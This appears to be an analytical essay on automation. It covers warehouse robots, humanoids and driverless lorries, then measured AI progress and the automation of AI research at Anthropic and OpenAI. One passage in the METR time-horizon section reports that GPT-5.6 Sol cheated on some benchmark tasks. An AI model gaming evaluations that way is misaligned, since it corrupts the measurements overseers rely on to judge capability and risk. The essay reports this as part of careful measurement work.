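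Early systems followed rules that experts had written, such as "if fewer than 40 cases are left, order another 100". Rules are easy to check, but somebody has to write a new one for every exception. The US military had a famous early success with a more ambitious program, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), during the Gulf crisis of 1991. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2003 edition), DART planned the transport of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and it produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods. The Pentagon's research agency said that this one program had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. But DART could save only planning time, because the ships and aircraft didn't travel any faster.

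Most modern systems treat the whole problem as one of optimisation. The software looks for the cheapest plan that respects limits such as the size of a lorry and the hours a driver may work. Suppose a retailer sells an average of 100 cases of coffee a week in each of four cities, and sales in each city typically differ from the forecast by 20 cases. If the errors follow a bell curve, a depot needs about 33 spare cases to avoid running out in 95% of weeks, so four local depots need 132 between them. One central depot would need only 66, because high sales in one city often coincide with low sales in another. (For four independent cities, the typical error in the total is only twice the error for one.)

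If a spare case costs $4 a week to store, the central depot saves $264 a week on storage. But it also makes journeys longer, and if that adds $300 a week, the local depots are cheaper. Driverless lorries that cut the extra cost to $200 would make the central depot the better choice. If better forecasts then halved the errors, the central depot would save only $132 on storage, and the local depots would be cheaper again. An improvement in one part of the system can therefore change the best decision in another.

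Routes are harder to optimise because the number of possibilities grows quickly. A van can make three deliveries in six different orders, but 20 deliveries in about 2.4 billion billion. Programs use shortcuts to find a good route without checking every order.

Companies can now add AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent could read a supplier's email about a shipment that will be four days late, work out which warehouses will run short, and run the optimisation program to get a new plan. It would handle exceptions that written rules could not. Like DART, it would speed up the planning but would not unload the goods.

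Software can also make existing machines more productive. Amazon uses a set of AI models called DeepFleet to direct robot traffic in its warehouses. The company says DeepFleet cut the robots' travel time by 10% (Infobae, *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos*, 2026). If the robots spent all their time travelling, a million of them could then make as many trips as 1.11 million did before. The gain would be smaller if they spend much of the day waiting for people.

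### Fixed machines and factory robots

The oldest warehouse machines, such as conveyor belts, sorting machines and stationary robot arms, are fixed in place. They work quickly because goods reach them in a predictable place and position. Ports have used similar methods on a larger scale. Rotterdam's Delta terminal began moving containers with driverless vehicles in 1993, on ground closed to ordinary traffic. Driverless lorries began carrying freight on public roads in Texas only in 2025, so a machine that works on a closed site may need decades more development before it can work elsewhere.

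Fixed machines also work poorly when a warehouse handles small quantities of many different products. According to ZDNet Korea, people have to step in when tasks change often or items are unusual, and warehouses then depend on temporary staff at busy times.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counts industrial robots, mostly factory arms, every year. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, puts the number in use at the end of 2025 at 5 million, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59% of new robots handle materials or load and unload other machines, and 16% weld or solder.

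Sözcü's *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı* gives more exact IFR totals of 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 new ones in 2025. Since the number in use rose by about 420,000, roughly 180,000 of the new robots replaced old ones. When the number of robots grows slowly, much of production has to go to replacements, which is one difference between today's industry and the rapid doublings in the economic models.

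Almost all the growth in installations came from China. Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, nearly 60,000 more than the year before, while the world total rose by about 61,000. Installations in the rest of the world were almost unchanged at about 249,000. Installations rose 12% in the United States but fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany.

Robot orders in North America are growing slowly too. The Robot Report's *Q2 2026 robotics demand increased across industries, reports A3* (2026) gives figures from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group. North American companies ordered 17,995 industrial robots worth $1.166 billion in the first half of 2026, up 2.0% in number and 6.6% in value from the first half of 2025. Orders from carmakers fell by 25%, but orders from the semiconductor and electronics industries rose by 35%.

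PYMNTS's *Warehouses Buy Robots and Hire Workers at Once* (2026) describes the same 18,000 robots as warehouse orders. This must be a mistake, because A3's breakdown includes car plants, drug companies and metalworking firms. PYMNTS also suggests that the value of orders grew faster than the number of robots because warehouses are buying more capable systems. But the average price rose only about 4.5%, which ordinary price increases or a different mix of customers could explain.

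According to A3's figures, the average robot cost about $65,000. Collaborative robots, which limit their force so they can work near people, averaged about $41,000. Both prices are within the $30,000 to $100,000 range assumed in the models of robot payback. But automating a job usually costs more than the robot itself, because the factory also has to pay for grippers, safety equipment and installation.

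### Amazon's robots and workers

Amazon has more robots than any other organisation. It began in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, whose wheeled robots bring whole shelves to workers, who then don't have to walk the aisles. It passed one million robots in June 2025. According to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026), most of them are still shelf-carrying platforms rather than humanoids.

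Picking one object off a shelf is much harder than moving the shelf, and Amazon has introduced robot arms more slowly than shelf-moving robots. It first tested Robin, an arm with eight suction cups that lifts parcels out of untidy piles, in 2021 and put it to work in a Florida warehouse in 2022. Cardinal, which began work in Nashville later that year, packs parcels of up to 50 pounds tightly into carts. Sparrow picks individual products, using AI to tell hundreds of millions of them apart. Vulcan, the newest, has force sensors that give it a sense of touch. It has worked in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025, but Infobae reports that Amazon doesn't plan to extend its use until 2027.

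Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026. It is also building more robot factories, including one in Indiana that will cost over $100 million and should open by 2028. Even a company that designs its own robots and owns the warehouses they work in takes years to put a working machine into wide use.

Despite its robots, Amazon still had about 1.576 million employees at the end of 2025, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*. The article cautions against comparing this figure with the number of robots, because it covers all of Amazon's businesses. Staffing per site is more informative. *Amazon's Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%* (Ticong, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal finding that the average number of employees per site had fallen to a 16-year low, and that robots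 helped with about three-quarters of deliveries.

A company can use less labor per parcel and still employ more people. If robots cut the work per parcel by 30% while the number of parcels doubles, the company needs 40% more workers. If the number of parcels rises by only 20%, it needs 16% fewer.

JawaPos's *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026) describes internal Amazon documents, obtained by the New York Times, with estimates that automation could let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033. These are jobs Amazon would otherwise have added as it grew, not layoffs. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's ideas and not its overall hiring plan. Staff numbers per site are falling, which makes it believable that automation will reduce hiring, but not necessarily by as much as estimated.

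Amazon emphasizes the skilled jobs that robots create. It says that its most advanced warehouses need 30% more people in maintenance, reliability and engineering. But if such staff made up 5% of a site's workforce, a 30% increase would add only 1.5% to the total.

Robots also change the work of the people who remain. When robots bring shelves to a picker, the next shelf can arrive as soon as the last item is in its box. The picker becomes the slowest part of the process and loses the short breaks that walking between shelves used to provide. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at more than 150 automated and traditional warehouses, in a study that Spider's Web summarises. Severe injuries were 40% lower in the automated warehouses, but less serious ones, mainly from strain and repeated movements, were 77% higher. At those rates, an automated warehouse would have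 more injuries overall unless severe injuries were nearly twice as common as less serious ones in traditional warehouses.

The data cover 2016 to 2019, so they may not describe Amazon's current robots. But the study finds physical harm that counting parcels per hour would not reveal, and its explanation is plausible. A partly automated process often moves at the speed of its last human step, so a company has a strong reason to speed up that step and eventually automate it.

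### Humanoids in warehouses

A humanoid robot could in principle work in a building designed for people and switch jobs when orders change, which would avoid much of the cost of rebuilding a warehouse around fixed machines. The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* estimates that manufacturers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use in 2025. It reports sales of 117,500 ordinary transport and logistics robots in the same year.

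Many of the humanoids aren't yet doing productive work. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) reports that companies and research institutes bought some of them to collect data for training AI. The market research firm Counterpoint estimates that about 2,000 humanoids were in logistics in 2025, or 11% of all those installed, according to ZDNet Korea. This implies a total of about 18,000, compared with the IFR's 7,000. The figures may differ because the IFR counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres and excludes those for research and entertainment.

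One of the longest-running warehouse deployments is in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit takes totes (plastic storage boxes) from mobile robots and puts them on conveyor belts. GXO, which runs warehouses for other businesses, tested Digit there in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024 to pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them. GXO (2024) called this the industry's first formal commercial deployment of humanoids.

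By November 2025, Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, according to Agility's announcement in Robotics and Automation News (2025). That averages about 200 a day for the whole site over the 17 months since the contract. In October 2026, GXO and Agility were still giving the total as more than 100,000, so the total doesn't indicate whether Digit became any faster after November 2025.

The two companies plan to use Digit at two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027. A paying customer's plan to expand is better evidence than the number of totes. But Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026) points out that the companies haven't disclosed the number of robots, the running costs or how long Digit takes to pay for itself. Digit will reach a third site more than three years after the first test.

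China Post's mail centre in Hangzhou has a larger and much faster group of robots. Its 45 robots pick up small parcels, turn them over, scan them, remove oddly shaped ones and put the rest on the belt that feeds a sorting machine. Global Times, citing a WeChat post by the robots' developer, Robotera, reported that each robot was designed to handle 1,200 parcels an hour and passed 1,500 within three months.

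At 1,500 parcels an hour each, the 45 Hangzhou robots could feed about 1.6 million parcels into a sorting machine if they ran all day. That is about 0.3% of the 634 million parcels that Chinese couriers handled on an average day during the 2025 Double 11 shopping season. This is an upper limit, because it allows no time for breakdowns, maintenance or gaps between deliveries.

By the same arithmetic, a full rollout might not need a huge number of robots. About 17,600 could feed each of those 634 million parcels into a sorting machine once. If each parcel passed through three sorting centres, the number would be about 53,000, less than a sixth of the industrial robots that China installed in 2025. Manufacturing capacity might therefore be a smaller obstacle than making the robots work reliably at thousands of different sites. These robots would only feed the sorting machines, so people would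 still have to load the vans and carry the parcels upstairs unless other machines took over that work.

CJ Logistics in South Korea is at an earlier stage. The Korea Times' *CJ Logistics deploys humanoid robots at warehouses in Korea* reports that two humanoids put cushioning material into boxes at the company's warehouse in Yongin. The company wants them to learn picking, sorting, inspection and packing later. For now, the data the robots collect are probably worth more to the company than the labour they save.

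Humanoid robots may not keep their human shape. According to ZDNet Korea, manufacturers are replacing legs with wheels and hands with simple grippers, which makes the robots cheaper and less complex. Warehouses have flat floors, so legs offer little advantage there. These changes should help robots spread in logistics, but the robots will be less useful for wiring a new factory or repairing a roof.

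### Driverless lorries

Driverless freight has also moved beyond tests, though only on selected roads. Aurora Innovation, an American company, began running driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. By October it had completed more than 100,000 driverless miles, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. Some of these lorries carried a human observer at the request of one of Aurora's partners, so driverless miles didn't always save labour.

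In February 2026, Aurora announced that it had tripled its network to ten routes between five pairs of cities. The longest is about 1,000 miles, from Fort Worth to Phoenix. A human driver has to stop and rest on a trip that long, but the software can keep going, which Aurora estimates can nearly halve the travel time. This makes long motorway journeys the most attractive to automate first.

Bad weather restricted Aurora's driverless lorry operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. Aurora says its latest software, after more than four million tests, can drive through rain, fog and heavy wind. If the software works as described, one release could allow the same lorries to run on many more days, which would show how suddenly a physical service can improve once the vehicles exist.

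In October 2025, Aurora aimed to have hundreds of driverless lorries by the end of 2026. A year later, its managers said that late components and quality checks at partner factories had slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). They hoped to reach their target production rate by early December.

RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reports that Aurora had revenue of $3 million and a loss of $234 million in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 a mile, a lorry driving 1,000 miles a day would earn about $180,000 a quarter, so 17 fully used lorries could bring in $3 million. Revenue had tripled in a year. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in a little over six years, but one year's growth from such a small base is weak evidence that the rate will last, especially if factories can't deliver the lorries.

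### What still limits robots

A person can easily pick up a bag of rice, a glass jar and a tangled charging cable, but this is harder for a robot because each object needs a different grip and amount of force, and the bag changes shape as it moves. Suction cups work well on flat parcels but poorly on loose cloth, and a camera can't measure how hard a gripper is squeezing. This is why Amazon gave Vulcan force sensors and CJ Logistics is working with a specialist in robot hands. The IFR lists robust manipulation among the improvements humanoids need before they can become everyday tools.

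Reliability matters more as robots get faster. If the 45 robots in Hangzhou each handled 1,500 parcels an hour and made a mistake with 1% of them, they would make 675 mistakes an hour. If a worker needed 30 seconds to correct each one, the site would need about six people to correct them all. With mistakes on 0.1% of parcels, one person could do it in just over half of each hour. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look small in a demonstration, but it would remove most of the remaining labour.

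IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* argues that humanoids have to match the automation factories already use on speed, energy use and maintenance costs. A humanoid that loads a conveyor belt therefore competes with both a worker and a fixed arm that may do the same job faster. It is most useful where the work changes too often for the fixed arm but not so much that the humanoid keeps needing help.

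Training data for robots are also scarce. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but no comparable collection records how much force a hand used and what happened when an object slipped. Companies have to produce much of this data with robots. CJ Logistics combines camera and sensor data with simulations, which are cheaper but may misrepresent how real packaging bends or sticks.

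More robots will collect more data, which may make them good enough for more customers. This feedback could speed up adoption considerably, especially if skills carried over between tasks, so that a million hours of putting cushioning into boxes also helped a robot load a lorry. If every task needed its own data, progress would be closer to the slow, task-by-task automation that Jones and Tonetti expect.

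Even a capable robot needs to exchange information with a site's stock system, receive boxes at the right height and stop safely when someone walks past. Robotera says its robots need no changes to the production line, which could save considerable time and money. But the Hangzhou robots work beside already installed sorters, scanners and mobile robots, which a less modern warehouse would have to install first.

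### Judging the pace from orders and pilots

Current growth rates depend heavily on what one counts. The doubling times below assume that each rate continues:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot orders in North America, first half of 2026 (The Robot Report) | 2% | 35 years |
| Industrial robots in use worldwide, 2025 (IFR) | 9% | 8 years |
| Sales of transport and logistics robots, 2025 (IFR) | 21% | 3.6 years |
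| Humanoids in logistics, forecast for 2025–2030 (ZDNet Korea) | 109% | 11 months |

Only the last row is close to the yearly doublings in the models of an industrial explosion, and it is a forecast that starts from just 2,000 robots. If it came true, logistics would have about 80,000 humanoids by 2030, equal to less than 2% of the industrial robots in use today. The third row is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a sample of 238 suppliers that the IFR doesn't scale up to the whole industry.

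Forecasts for humanoids differ even more than the current counts. TechCentral.ie reports that Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, almost 13 times the IFR's count for 2025, and 1.2 million in 2030. The IFR expects factories worldwide to install 806,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2029, so Bank of America is predicting that humanoids, which have few proven uses, will overtake industrial robots within about five years. This could happen if humanoids suddenly became much more useful, but sales in 2025 give little reason to assume they will.

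Pilots are poor evidence about the pace of automation because companies choose the site, the task and the results they publish. They are unlikely to start with a warehouse that has bad floors and unusual products, so later sites may be harder. The most important number they leave out is often the amount of human help. The IFR says that many humanoids still need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. A company could move 100,000 totes with one operator per robot, which saves no labour, or with one operator supervising ten robots, which saves nine-tenths of it.

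Pilot projects can also make future progress look slower than it will be. A warehouse has to train each new worker, but a company can send better software to every compatible robot overnight. Robotera's robots became 25% faster in under three months. If better software was the reason, robots at the next site could start at the higher speed. But the robots may have sped up because staff learned to arrange the parcels better, which staff at other sites would have to learn for themselves.

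Better AI could quickly raise the output of existing robots, but only within the limits of their hardware. Aurora's lorries can drive on more days after a software update because they already have wheels, brakes and sensors. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots have no arms, so even a superintelligent controller couldn't make them pick a bar of soap off a shelf until a factory had built arms and a technician had installed them.

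## Measured AI progress and the automation of AI research

Progress in software is easier to measure than progress in robots, because researchers can test a new AI model on the same tasks as its predecessor the day it comes out. Results from the past two years have shown steady trends, accelerations and jumps, sometimes for the same model.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. The agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the agent may need only a few minutes.

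Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. That is seven and a half doublings, or one about every three months. Anthropic says the overall trend is a doubling every four months, down from every seven months earlier.

The measured growth rate depends heavily on which tasks METR uses. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the same models' horizons with a new set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time is 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. The research institute Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024, around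 the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Some acceleration in 2024 therefore looks real, but its size is very uncertain.

By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to 20 months of progress at the trend since 2023. Errors this large make it impossible to tell from the test whether the newest models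 are still on the trend.

Progress on a related test looks closer to a jump. *Think Fast* measured the length of task a model can do without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already manages 15 to 40 minutes, which would put it about three years ahead of the forecast. However, Astra scored close to the test's maximum, which makes the estimate uncertain. The full range is 8 minutes to an hour, and at 8 minutes Astra would be little more than a year ahead.

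### Epoch's index

Because the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than fifty benchmarks, it can still separate two models that have both reached the top of the easier tests. As Globaia explains, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distance between models means anything. The method assumes that a model's score on any one benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

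Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. On this measure, AI progress accelerated once, in 2024, and then continued at a steady rate for about two years.

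A straight trend can still include some large steps. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier, compared with the 3.7 expected from the trend. Astra raised the record by 4.5 points, 86 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. At 14 or 15 points a year, the expected rise was about 3.4, and up to one point of the gain may come from Epoch re-estimating its scores. Astra's gain on the index was therefore close to ordinary, despite its result on the reasoning test.

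The newest figure is harder to interpret. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, a score of 174, seven points above Astra's score in September. The trend would give a rise of 2.6 points over those 67 days, and the extra 4.4 points equal nearly four months of progress at the trend rate. But the two scores come from different editions of the index, and new editions can change old scores by several points. GPT-4, for example, scored 125.8 in an earlier edition and 122 in the one Globaia uses. The scores also have wide margins of error, and Epoch's 90% range for Gemini 3 Pro, 151.5 to 158.4, covers about six months of progress.

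A safer calculation starts from GPT-5, because its score is always 150. The record rose 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. That is 19 points a year, about 1.4 times the trend. If the calculation stops at Astra, the rate is 16 points a year. Nearly all the public evidence of a recent acceleration therefore comes from the past few months.

### Why one benchmark can jump

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI on small, unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported 62.7% for Astra with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This increase took less than six months, while Epoch's index rose at roughly its usual rate.

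Both results can be right because equal gains in ability can produce unequal gains in a benchmark score. Suppose a game needs 20 correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 77% of the time finishes 0.5% of games, and one that gets each move right 98% of the time finishes about two-thirds. The second model finishes more than a hundred times as many games, though its accuracy on each move is only about 27% higher. In Epoch's formula, a test like this has a large *a*. With *a* = 0.8 and *D* = 166, a rise in ability from 160 to 167 points, which takes six months at the usual rate, raises the score from 0.8% to 69%.

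The index also spreads its estimate over many tests, so the score on one test can jump without changing the total much. Part of a jump can come from outside the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory during a game. A developer could also improve its score by training on similar games once it knows the benchmark exists. AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity can't be applied here because ARC-AGI-3 had no earlier trend to extrapolate.

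Useful work often resembles the 20-move game. A system that makes an error in one of every ten steps of a research project needs constant supervision, but it may need almost none once that rate falls to one in a thousand. Steady progress on the index therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change in what AI is good for, which was Gwern's objection to trends in perplexity.

Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects. The three other models compared in the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* scored between 18% and 21%. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its September predecessor. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, including on tasks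 it wasn't explicitly trained to do. This hints that better general AI could ease the shortage of robot training data. But the simulation doesn't include worn grippers or unexpected kinds of packaging, and Anthropic chose which results to publish.

Progress is much slower on some other abilities. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, in which AI systems struggled to learn from their earlier attempts. A research assistant that can't learn this way may repeat its mistakes on every new project, even if it does well on tests that start afresh each time.

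### How much AI research AI does

Models of an intelligence explosion depend on how much AI research AI can take over, and the only detailed figures come from the developers. Anthropic divides the work of developing its models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of it Claude does, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level request and a person then approves the result. Globaia reports that the share of work Claude led each month from March to August 2026 was 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. By August, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully automated.

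Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings. Staff who checked them agreed exactly with 59% and came within one level on 97%. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly just 35% of the time, so Claude seems to apply the scale at least as consistently as people do. Anthropic is still reporting on itself, though, and "leads" covers everything from a quick fix to a long experiment.

The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.35 times faster. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude work on together. The hardest part to hand over may be deciding what to do. Epoch's separate map of 62 research tasks puts choosing projects, dividing up computing power and deciding what to release at level 1, where AI helps people think but people decide.

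Anthropic's other figures fit this pattern. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up a small training program. Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In these cases, someone else had set the goal and could easily check the result.

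In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents had to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

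OpenAI makes a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

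The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement. If he is right, higher scores on general benchmarks don't automatically mean better performance at research.

Independent evidence is scarce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and developers have since released better models. But the judges were experts who didn't work for the developer,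 and they found the same weakness that Anthropic describes, good execution with poor judgement.

### Whether research has become faster

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report called a speedup of more than twofold plausible, and METR calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

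METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published its findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of Epoch's index before October 2025, and about 29 a year since. These are the main estimates of the speed-up:

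| Estimate | Speed-up | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Leaves out the newest internal models |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Some of the gain may be catching up with rivals |
| METR, with other developers' models added | 1.4 | Rivals may have tuned earlier models to these benchmarks |
| METR's overall judgement | 2 (1.3 to 3) | Covers only well-specified tasks |
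| Anthropic staff, about their own work | 12 | Informal polls on Slack |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR's index may also overstate real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check.

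The estimate of 1.4 matches the public record from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, part of its later progress was imitation, which is easier than discovery and doesn't depend on AI doing research. The larger estimate is more relevant if the rivals' older scores were inflated. METR doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The polls deserve the least weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their speed-up. A researcher who finishes an analysis ten times faster may also spend the saved time on analyses that weren't worth doing.

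Still, doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each supply half of AI progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the pace of algorithmic improvement. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

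If this is right, the more severe bottlenecks in Whitfill and Wu's data look less likely. If labour couldn't replace experiments at all, even infinitely productive researchers couldn't have tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. But the calculation assumes that labour and computing power can partly replace each other, so it can't prove that they can. AI may also have helped Anthropic get more information from each experiment.

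Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, approaches the same question through the amount of code engineers produce. If programming used to take half of an engineer's time and the other half was a strict bottleneck, faster programming could at most double each engineer's output of code. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase, so either AI has sped up the other half too, or much of the extra code is less valuable. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

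A doubled pace also doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion has begun. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, feedback too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace to a new constant level. If AI contributes about a 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic, as Globaia reports from an AI Futures Project calculation, feedback at about 40% of the self-sustaining strength would be enough to produce it. Ben Norman and two co-writers at *Scheme* argue that a single jump, perhaps from one larger training run, fits METR's data just as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

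Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models are evidence for the loop. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but says the later internal models don't. The internal models are better evidence than another public benchmark would be, but they come from a few months at one company. A second yearly rise of 29 points would make a higher rate hard to dispute, but only a rise well above 29 would show that the rate was still increasing.

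### The distance between developers

The index can be used to test the idea of a single winner. If AI research already gave the leader a growing advantage, the same company should stay in front for longer and longer. Globaia counts 12 changes of leader between March 2023 and November 2026, about one every three and a half months. GPT-4 led for far longer than that in 2023 and early 2024, so later leads have been shorter on average.

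The margins between leading models can be very small. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point, according to ProPakistani. At the usual rate of progress, a gain of one point takes less than four weeks. Anthropic had not led since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. In November, Fable 5.2 beat its rivals on a test of long programming tasks, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on a test of business processes, 53.9% to 51.4%.

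Open models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a separate scale, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points in September. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The gap of about 12 points is substantial, but three developers scored within about two points of one another, which suggests that the methods for reaching that level have spread widely.

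This record is fairly strong evidence that no developer has yet turned a head start into a lasting lead. It's weaker evidence about the future, because AI did little of the research during most of those years. If a company kept good automated researchers to itself, its rivals could fall further behind even if they could buy its older models.

### What unreleased models hide

The public rankings compare released models, but developers use better ones internally before release. METR learned of three recent internal models at Anthropic. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, a variant of Model 3, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic already had Model 4 when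 it released them. The early version of Model 3 that METR tested was also better at AI research than the released version.

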